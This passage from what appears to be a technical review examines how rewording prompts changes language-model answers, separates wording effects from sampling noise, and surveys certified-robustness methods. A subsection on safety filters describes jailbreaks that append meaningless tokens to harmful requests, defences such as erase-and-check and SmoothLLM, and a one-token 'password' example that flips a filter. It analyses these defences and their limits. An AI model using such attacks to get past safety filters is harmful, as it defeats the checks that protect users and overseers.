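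This kind of irregularity can arise without exponential growth if some questions lie close to a boundary between two answers and each rewording pushes them in a slightly different direction. Hua and colleagues' human check fits this explanation better than chaos, because most of their questions gave the same result under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was also far less consistent on the hard questions of GPQA than on ARC-Challenge, as would be expected if the unstable answers were mostly low-confidence ones.

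### Reducing the effect

The simplest remedy is to ask in several ways and take the most common answer. When Salinas and Morstatter did this across output formats, ChatGPT's accuracy was 79.9 per cent, slightly above that of its best single format. A clearer prompt may also help. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and had a judge model score the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation in their scores, a pattern they call a scaling law.

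Part of that relationship between average score and variation is arithmetic, because a single low score lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. If all 11 responses to an instruction score 90, the standard deviation is zero. If one drops to 20, the average falls to 83.6 and the standard deviation rises to about 20. The practical test is more convincing, because a program that added technical terms and explicit directions to prompts reduced the variation in scores by 40.7 per cent on programming tasks.

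Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to equivalent prompts. One method, Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), shows the model two wordings of the same example and minimizes

L = λ₁ L_original + λ₂ L_paraphrase + λ₃ D

The first two terms penalize wrong answers to each wording, D measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are for the two wordings, and the λs set the balance between the terms. Contrastive methods apply a similar idea to the model's internal vectors, pulling equivalent prompts together and pushing different ones apart. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends this idea to attention weights and the feed-forward networks. Another approach, which *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) mentions in its literature review, leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small second model to rewrite each query in words the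 main model handles better.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared such methods on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others from different kinds of task. The simplest approach, training on many templates but using only one in each batch, generally did at least as well as the special loss functions. For the smallest Llama model, it raised the score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, several of the methods lowered the score with the worst template.

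The gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40 to 57 per cent of performance under every method. The main score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference, so some of this gap may again come from how answers are scored. A second measure, which ranks the possible answers, put the methods in mostly the same order.

The special loss functions changed what they targeted, but the changes didn't carry over to inputs unlike those used in training. PPCL brought the Llama models' output probabilities closer together on the kinds of task they had trained on, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. The contrastive method separated the vectors clearly when the prompt came with its correct answer, as in training, but hardly at all when the prompt was given alone.

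Sadrieh and Štefánik also found that, for 57 to 64 per cent of the model's parameters, at least two templates implied changes of opposite sign, which partly cancel if training averages them. To reduce this cancellation, Sadrieh's thesis uses a method that discards the smallest changes, finds the direction most templates share for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. In models where training updated every parameter, this and a related method nearly halved the variation in individual results, with little loss of accuracy. The other training methods raised average scores without reliably making individual answers more consistent.

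## Separating the effect of wording from random sampling

When a model gives a different answer to a reworded prompt, random sampling may be the cause. At any temperature above zero, two runs of the same prompt can differ even if the model doesn't amplify small differences. A program that ignores its prompt and writes a random digit at every step shows this. Two runs disagree at about nine in ten positions from the start, but the disagreement doesn't grow, because each digit is independent of the earlier ones. Varied output from a sampled model is therefore not evidence of chaos on its own.

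Giving both runs the same random draws, as in the ring experiment, would remove this source of variation, but most commercial services don't let users control the draws. The alternative is to measure how much variation the draws cause and separate it from the rest.

### Splitting the variance into three parts

Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write p_qw for the chance that the model answers question q correctly with wording w, p_q for the average of that chance over all wordings of the question, and p for the average over all questions. Then

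Y − p = (p_q − p) + (p_qw − p_q) + (Y − p_qw)

The first bracket is how much easier the question is than average, the second is how much this wording helps or hurts, and the third is the luck of the draw in this run. The second bracket averages to zero over the wordings of any one question, and the third averages to zero over repeated runs of any one prompt. When we square both sides and take the average, the products of different brackets therefore vanish, leaving

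Var(Y) = E[(p_q − p)²] + E[(p_qw − p_q)²] + E[p_qw(1 − p_qw)]

These terms are the variances due to question difficulty, wording and run-to-run randomness. They add up to p(1 − p) because Y is 0 or 1.

If a question has two equally common wordings, and a model answers one correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, its average accuracy is 70 per cent and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each wording is 0.2 from the average, so wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Random sampling contributes the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The 40-point gap between wordings accounts for only 19 per cent of the variance in individual answers.

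With a single question, difficulty contributes nothing to the variance. If we add a second question that the model always answers correctly, the total variance becomes 0.1275, of which difficulty contributes 0.0225, wording 0.02 and random sampling 0.085.

### Why one run per wording is not enough

Suppose a researcher runs each wording of the first question once. Half the time, one answer will be correct and the other wrong, and in one comparison out of twenty, the worse wording will succeed while the better one fails. If both wordings had the same 70 per cent chance of success, one answer would still be correct and the other wrong 42 per cent of the time, so a single disagreement is almost no evidence that the wording had an effect.

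Using many wordings doesn't help if each still gets one run. If half of them behave like the first wording and half like the second, and each gets K runs, the variance of their observed success rates is on average

0.04 + 0.17/K

With one run per wording, the variance in scores across wordings is 0.21, and a researcher cannot tell how much of it comes from wording. With ten runs per wording, the variance is 0.057, and the researcher can use the repeated runs to estimate how much comes from random sampling and subtract it. Brittlebench ran each prompt only once, so it could not make this correction.

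Measuring the effect of other kinds of edit has a similar problem, because they also change the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 per cent of its answers, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. They also reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases with altered gender or writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of similar length.

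The paraphrase is a good baseline for testing whether gender matters more than wording. But it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the answer to a paraphrased prompt is also a new random sample. Isolating that effect also requires running the unchanged prompt repeatedly, which Yang and colleagues did as a separate check on MedPerturb.

Repeated runs can also use different settings from the wording comparison they are meant to correct. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions about values such as national pride. For the nine open-weight models, they measured run-to-run noise at temperature 1 with a single wording, and the effect of 30 wordings at temperature 0. These two figures aren't parts of the same total variation, because they describe the model at different temperatures. For the commercial models, they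 varied the wording with default sampling on, so the measured wording effect includes noise from random sampling.

They report that noise exceeded the differences between models in 49 of 117 cases, but they calculated the noise by adding two standard deviations, when they should have added the variances and taken the square root. In the example above, their method would give 0.61 instead of the correct 0.46. They call their sum conservative, but it overstates the noise, which makes the threshold easier to cross.

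### A design that separates them

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four models on about 400 questions from three benchmarks. They gave each question in seven equivalent wordings and ran each wording five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, where it got only about 1 per cent right, so the correctness of its answers could vary little.

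The disagreement rates convert into variances. The probability that two independent runs of the same prompt disagree is twice the draw variance. If the runs use different wordings from a large pool, it is twice the sum of the draw and wording variances. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in 6.6 per cent of repeats and 17.2 per cent of comparisons between wordings. The draw variance is therefore 0.033 and the wording variance 0.053, so wording accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation within a question. That share is far larger than in the worked example, and it can't be an artefact of sampling.

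Attempts with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. So asking a question in five wordings, instead of repeating one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of getting all five right by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

### Why the published shares differ so much

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, from prediction noise, which comes from getting different answers to the same question. Changes in prompt format count as prediction noise, so this split can't isolate the effect of wording, but it does show how large the random part can be. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with about 1,000 answers to each question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two training runs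 of a programming model that began from the same checkpoint, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise.

These figures describe the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, where difficulty largely cancels out. Wang finds that models' success rates on individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution, with many questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For a single model, this distribution implies that difficulty and the draw each contribute half of the variance, p(1 − p). If a second model has the same chance of success on every question, subtracting the scores removes difficulty and adds the two models' draws, so the draws account for all of the variance. The draw's share therefore depends on whether we measure one model's score or the difference between two models' scores.

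Averaging over repeated answers can make comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison between models that solve about half of them can only detect differences of about 11 points or more. Matching the models question by question and averaging many answers reduces this minimum to between 2 and 4 points.

In creative tasks, the result depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each 100 times. An automated system scored the ideas for originality.

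| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in originality, but this isn't mainly prompt sensitivity. Five of the ten prompts changed the approach, for instance by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet or asking it to avoid generic ideas. Prompts with minor changes, including a paraphrase and random spelling errors, scored about the same as the baseline. The share for repeated runs is low partly because each originality score is an average over a whole response, which contained about 48 ideas on average, so much of the randomness had already averaged out.

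### Shares of an average and shares of an answer

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds an even smaller role for wording. It tested three models on 200 MMLU questions, with four wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, while all the wording terms together accounted for 2.7 per cent. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across the wordings.

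But this is the variance of the average score, not of individual answers. Leaving out models and temperatures, the variance of an average over N questions, V wordings and R repeats is

σ_q²/N + σ_w²/V + σ_qw²/(NV) + σ_r²/(NVR)

Here σ_q² is the variance from question difficulty, σ_w² the variance from wordings that help or hurt on all questions alike, σ_qw² the variance from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others, and σ_r² the variance from random sampling. Suppose that, for a single answer, σ_q² is 0.10, σ_w² is 0, σ_qw² is 0.04 and σ_r² is 0.06. Wording then accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in single answers and random sampling for 30 per cent. If scores are averaged over 200 questions, with four wordings of each question and eight repeats of each wording, wording accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in the average and random sampling for less than 2 per cent.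 Wording can therefore have a small share of the variance in Messing's analysis even if it changes many individual answers.

A single faulty prompt can also reverse the result. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the wording share from 2.7 to 70 per cent. As in the earlier disputes over scoring, most of that apparent sensitivity would have come from how the test collected its answers.

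In a second test, three language models judged whether 141 responses to hazardous requests were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in their ratings. The overall effect of rewording the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5 per cent, but another 12.4 per cent came from rewordings that affected the judges differently. Quoting only the overall effect would make the ratings seem much less sensitive to wording than they are.

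A larger test can give false confidence because adding questions shrinks every term in the formula except σ_w²/V. Messing checked this with judges' ratings of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals based on one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78 per cent of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for that one judge and wording.

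### What remains at temperature zero

When Faghih and colleagues ran the same wording repeatedly with greedy decoding, correctness still differed between runs in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases, compared with up to 16.4 per cent for different wordings. They attribute the variation between repeats to the servers and software, which is consistent with the evidence on rounding.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) report much more variation. They ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies on six tasks, repeating each configuration 30 times. For three of the strategies, all using GPT-4.1 Nano, they also compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on three tasks. Scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. They conclude that random token choice isn't the main source of the instability.

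The experiment doesn't support that conclusion about the model itself, because these strategies make many calls to the model and can add randomness of their own. One of them, Fleet of Agents, runs several lines of reasoning and selects among them with a procedure modelled on genetic evolution. Potamitis and colleagues list the strategies' randomness and the provider's servers as possible causes of the variation. The experiment shows that temperature zero doesn't make such a system repeatable, but not whether the model amplified a small difference.

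Their variance split is also easy to misread. It attributes only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the variance to repeats and leaves about a quarter unexplained, but the repeat term seems to capture only whether a run as a whole went better or worse than others. If a model gets question 5 right and question 8 wrong in one run, then the reverse in the next, its total score stays the same and the variation counts as unexplained. So most of that quarter is probably run-to-run randomness on individual questions.

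Lowering the temperature can also move variance from one source to another. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature can also turn draw variance into wording variance. Suppose the answers in the worked example are single tokens. At temperature zero, the 90 per cent wording is always right, while the 50 per cent wording, a near tie, is either always right or always wrong. If it is always wrong, the draw variance falls from 0.17 to zero and the wording variance rises from 0.04 to 0.25. The model hasn't become more sensitive to wording, because its scores for each token are unchanged.

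### Whether the shares point to chaos

A variance share describes how answers differ at the end of a run, not how the difference arose. The 0.04 in the worked example could come from a model immediately misreading a word or from a small difference that grows over a thousand tokens, and no decomposition of the variance in the final scores can distinguish the two.

A large wording share may count against chaos in sampled text. If generated answers lost all statistical dependence on the prompt's wording, as orbits of the logistic map do on their starting points, every wording of a question would have the same chance of a right answer, and the wording share would be zero however unpredictable each run was. Qwen's wording share of 62 per cent on TruthfulQA means that some wordings reliably do better than others across repeated runs, which is an ordinary dependence on the input. A share near zero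 would be ambiguous, because a model that handled every wording equally well would also produce one. With greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, wording must account for all the variation within a question, whether or not the system is chaotic.

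## Proofs that an answer cannot change

Repeated runs can show how often rewording changes an answer, but they can't rule out that some untried wording would change it. Certified robustness does rule this out for a stated set of changes. If f is the model, x is one particular input and S(x) is the set of altered versions that the claim covers, a certificate is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

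Each proof covers only one input, so certifying 700 out of 1,000 reviews guarantees nothing about the next review. A proof can also hold for a wrong answer, because it shows only that the answer stays the same. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model provably gives the right answer under every change in the set.

No useful classifier can have a certificate for every input, because there must be some inputs where replacing one word changes the answer. We can turn any text into any other of the same length by replacing one word at a time, so if no replacement ever changed the answer, all texts of that length would get the same answer. The practical question is how many realistic inputs are one word away from a different answer.

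For a very short text, checking every variant can prove that the answer cannot change. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, counted 2,951 variants of "you 've seen them a million times" with up to three typos. Longer texts have far too many variants to check. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed every word of a film review to change to a similar word, which gave a median of 10³¹ variants per review.

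### Interval bound propagation

Both groups used interval bound propagation to avoid checking variants one by one. This method replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain its value for every permitted variant.

Suppose one word of a review can be any of three words, whose vectors are (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.3). The first component then lies between 0.8 and 1.1 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. If the next layer computes 2a − b from these components, its largest possible value is 2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 2.0 and its smallest is 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1. The three words actually give 1.8, 1.1 and 1.9. The range is slightly too wide because it allows for the vector (1.1, 0.2), which belongs to none of the words, but a range computed this way always includes every value the words can give.

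Other operations have similar rules. For a function that never decreases, applying it to both ends of the range gives the new range. The product of two uncertain numbers lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. An attention weight is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and all the other scores are at the bottom of theirs. At the end, if the lowest possible score of the correct answer is above the highest possible score of every other answer, no permitted combination of words can change the result. If the ranges overlap, the method can't tell whether some combination would change it.

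Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes for each word and tested the method on small networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary convolutional network classified 89 per cent of the original reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to 7.9 per cent when a search program looked for harmful substitutions, and interval bounds could certify only 0.1 per cent of the reviews. Replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed one verdict from negative to positive.

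They then trained the network to reduce the worst-case error that the bounds allow. Certified accuracy rose to 74.2 per cent. The search program could lower accuracy only to 75.0 per cent, so the certified figure was at most 0.8 points below the true worst-case accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89 to 81 per cent. Among reviews where a substitution caused an error, the ordinary network had been more than 70 per cent confident in its original answer in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for the robust network. Low confidence is therefore a poor warning sign in an ordinary network when someone is deliberately searching for the worst wording.

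Huang and colleagues wanted to certify answers against a limited number of changes, such as up to three typos. Separate ranges for every character can't enforce that limit, because they allow all the characters to change at once. Suppose a sentence's vectors start at x, one typo moves them by a, and another moves them by b. Both typos together move them to x + a + b, which is halfway between x + 2a and x + 2b. A shape whose corners are found by doubling each single-typo change therefore contains the result of every pair of typos, and tripling the changes covers three typos.

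The table gives their results for sentences from film reviews with up to three typos. Adversarial training means training on the most harmful typos a search program finds.

| Training | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy against the search program | Accuracy when every variant is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

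A failed search for a harmful wording is weak evidence that none exists. Adversarial training looks slightly better than training with interval bounds when judged by the search program's results, but in about half of all the test sentences, the full check found harmful typos that the program had missed.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds treat the numbers in a network as independent, even when they depend on the same input. If x is between 0 and 1, the interval for x − x runs from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. These errors compound across layers. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer outputs a + b and a − b. If the next layer does the same to those outputs, it produces 2a and 2b, which lie between −2 and 2, but the interval method gives −4 to 4. Each further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after ten pairs the interval is about a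 thousand times too wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, a 2022 paper, reports that for BERT the intervals became too loose to use.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers by bounding each number with linear functions of the changed word's vector instead of fixed limits. The two terms in x − x then cancel, as they should. Attention is harder because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

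xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so the program can carry it into the next layer. A similar inequality bounds the product from above.

The next table shows how far one word's vector can provably move without changing the model's classification of a Yelp review. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the classification when it replaces the original. All figures are averages.

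| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The certified distances shrink rapidly with depth, while the last column barely changes. This suggests that the deeper models are about as stable as the shallow one and the proofs are getting worse, though a vector between actual words might change the verdict at a shorter distance. With three layers, even the linear bounds certify only 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest harmful word. The test conditions also made verification easier. The sentences had at most 32 words, and Shi and colleagues removed the part of normalization that divides by the vector's spread, because that division loosens the bounds. They left out BERT because it was too hard to verify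 tightly.

Later verifiers can certify larger distances. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses shapes called zonotopes, which record the uncertainties that different numbers share. The method certified distances 28 times larger on average than those of the previous best method and, for the first time in transformers, covered synonyms at every position in a long text. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the fact that each product has two valid linear upper bounds and two valid linear lower bounds. Any weighted average of either pair is also valid, so the program searches for the weights that give the tightest result. On six-layer models it certified distances up to 3.6 times those of Shi and colleagues' method, but the average time per problem on one dataset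 rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

The deepest model they verified has six layers, and they verified it for a change to a single word. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is small by current standards, has 32 layers. All the models they verified are classifiers that read a text and output one label. They describe transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

One way to avoid the loss at every layer is to approximate several layers in a single step. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried this on a four-layer toy transformer. For a perturbation of 0.005, certifying layer by layer succeeded in 12.5 per cent of cases at layer 2 and in none at layer 3, whereas a single linear approximation recovered all the lost cases. But the paper estimates the error of that approximation from 30 sampled points, and the error could be larger between them, so the result is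 not a full proof.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for models of any size because it treats the model as a black box. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each component follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The vote can't change if the input moves by less than

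R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The formula comes from considering the worst-case classifier. Moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give answer A to a share p_A of the original cloud, the one whose share of A falls fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), while the runner-up answer's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two shares are equal when r reaches R.

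With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also makes the classifier less consistent. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p_A to 0.7 and raised p_B to 0.3, the radius would fall to 0.52.

Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the program estimates a lower limit for p_A from a finite number of runs. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all produce the same answer, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by about half. In both cases, there is still a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

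### Smoothing discrete text

Adding normally distributed noise to a word makes no sense, so text methods hide or delete words instead. Suppose the program keeps s of a text's n words at random and hides the rest, and someone has changed d words. If the program happens to hide all d, the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the original. The probability that at least one changed word remains visible is

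Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. No answer's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, so the winner is safe if p_A − p_B > 2Δ.

If a text has 20 words and the program keeps four, one changed word gives a Δ of 0.2, so with two possible answers the winner needs more than 70 per cent of the vote. Two changed words raise the requirement to about 87 per cent. Three would require more than 100 per cent, so no certificate is possible. For a single change, Δ is s/n, the share of words kept, so the program must hide more than half of the words to certify anything. This kind of smoothing reduces accuracy because the classifier has to answer reliably from the words that remain.

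Deleting words instead of masking them also covers changes that lengthen or shorten a text, because two texts that differ by an insertion can shrink to the same remaining words (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025). Their method, *AdaptDel*, adapts the deletion rate to the text's length, since longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be classifiable. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only four or five more edits, because allowing one more substitution multiplies the number of texts by about 10 million.

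*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to GPT-3.5 through its public interface, using 1,000 altered copies of each input. It reported average radii of 1.58 words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. These figures are better read as estimates than as proven limits, because they depend on more than the counting argument. The formula multiplies Δ by a "stability factor" between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 is an extra assumption about the model. The method also replaces hidden words with synonyms, which can reveal something about the hidden words, whereas the argument requires them to have no influence. In addition, the radius applies to a shortened input from which a language model has already removed the less important words, and a rewording could change which words it removes.

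Smoothing with random synonyms also lowers accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, a method of this kind, provided some robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 96 to 82 per cent.

### Certificates for safety filters

Some jailbreaks try to get past a model's safety training by adding apparently meaningless characters to the end of a harmful request. Two defences from 2023 offer guarantees against these attacks.

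Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful. Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter would flag on its own. If the system erases up to 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter is guaranteed to flag it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies only if the attack is a single block at the end of the prompt, no longer than the stated limit. It does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request as a story. The guarantee also doesn't protect harmless prompts, and each extra check is another chance to flag one by mistake.

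SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each and takes a majority vote on whether the model complied. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the vote does so with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With ten copies and an α of 0.8, this is 99.4 per cent. If α is 0.4, it is only 37 per cent, so voting makes the defence slightly weaker. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing α. The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives α by assuming that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails if at least k of the added characters are changed. The program can then calculate how likely its random changes are to alter at least k of them.

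Real attacks don't always fail after k character changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows an attack to survive k changes with probability up to ε, and models its success rate after i changes as a·e^(−bi) + c, with a, b and c fitted to data. This assumption is more believable, but the guarantee only covers attacks like those measured. If c is above zero, some attacks work however many characters change. An attack that works through its meaning would probably have a large c, because language models can still interpret text with a few typos.

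Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much broader protection in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They trained Llama-3-8B to judge prompts with many tokens hidden, and certified its majority vote using 100,000 runs per prompt. With 70 per cent of the tokens visible, they report a median certified radius of 8, meaning that changing up to 8 tokens anywhere in the user's text would not change the vote.

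The mathematics doesn't support this figure. Let ρ be the probability that the program hides every changed token. The theorem requires the winning margin to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof arrives at 2 − 2ρ. With 70 per cent of the tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single change, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible. A counterexample shows why the stricter condition is necessary. Suppose a filter approves any prompt in which a certain password is visible. Changing one token can insert that password, which will then be visible in 70 per cent of the runs, and the vote will flip. Keeping only 10 per cent of the tokens could certify at most six changes, not the reported median of 28. At that setting, the model's score on MMLU's academic questions fell to 34.2 per cent, about half its usual level. The defence may still work well in practice, even without a guarantee. In tests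 reported by Cheng and colleagues, one strong attack succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time with the defence and 84.2 per cent without it.

### Which certificates count against chaos

The proofs with interval and linear bounds apply to the network itself. For most of the reviews in Jia and colleagues' test, no permitted combination of synonyms can change the robust network's correct answer, even though there may be 10³¹ combinations. This refutes the claim that neural networks are inherently so chaotic that a small change to the input can always alter the output. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the same method could certify almost nothing for a network without special training. A failed proof does not show that a model is chaotic, and neither does a huge Lipschitz bound.

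Smoothing provides weaker evidence, because a majority vote can be stable even when the underlying system is chaotic. Suppose we run the logistic map for 100 steps from a start near 0.3 and ask whether the result is above 0.9. A tiny change to the start can reverse the answer. But if we repeat the calculation many times, each time adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the start, about 80 per cent of the answers will be "no". By Cohen and colleagues' formula, the vote provably can't change if the start moves by less than about 0.008. The map is still as chaotic as before, and the certificate describes only an average over many orbits. A smoothed language model can likewise have a certificate while its single answers vary, so the guarantee is useful only if the deployed product takes the vote.

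### Free-form answers and arbitrary paraphrases

Most certificates assume a short list of possible answers. In 2019, Jia and colleagues called it an open question whether interval bounds could be useful for tasks such as translation, where the output is text. A 2026 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, still describes end-to-end certification of token-by-token generation and instruction-following as a challenge that current guarantees largely do not cover.

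Near ties make it unrealistic to prove that a long text will stay identical. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, 4.3 per cent of predictions had logit margins below 0.05. If these near ties occurred independently, the chance of a 500-token text containing none would be about 3 in 10 billion. A proof would therefore need bounds far tighter than 0.05 on every score, at every step, for every permitted change to the prompt. A more sensible goal is to prove that all possible texts share some property, such as containing no dangerous dose. But the proof would have to follow every branch after each near tie, and someone would have to define "dangerous dose" precisely enough for a program to check.

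Arbitrary paraphrases are difficult for a different reason, which is that nobody has a complete list of them. Even extending a list of similar words soon groups words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues considered making a model treat similar words as identical, then the words similar to those, and so on. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this put 19,122 into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

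One alternative is to certify a model's behaviour under random changes to the prompt that keep its meaning, instead of under the worst possible change. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that such random changes shift the average output of a model's internal components in a consistent direction. Correcting for this shift, without retraining the model, increased the share of examples that the method could certify. The paper leaves long generated answers to future work.

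## What tests on sampled prompts can show about rare failures

Most evidence about a model's safety comes from running it on a sample of prompts and counting the failures, because nobody can yet prove much about long answers to freely worded prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts can put an upper limit on the failure rate across millions of untested ones, even if a stray comma can change an answer, as long as the tested prompts represent the prompts people will use. Inferring that a particular untested prompt is safe because a similar one passed requires failure probabilities to change little between similar prompts. Chaotic sensitivity would undermine that inference.

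### Why a failure rate does not need a smooth model

Let h(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x. The failure rate in use is the average over the prompts people send:

p = E[h(x)]

If a tester draws prompts independently from that same mix and runs each one once, every test has probability p of failing, so the number of failures in n tests follows a binomial distribution. This holds even if h jumps between 0 and 1 with every added comma.

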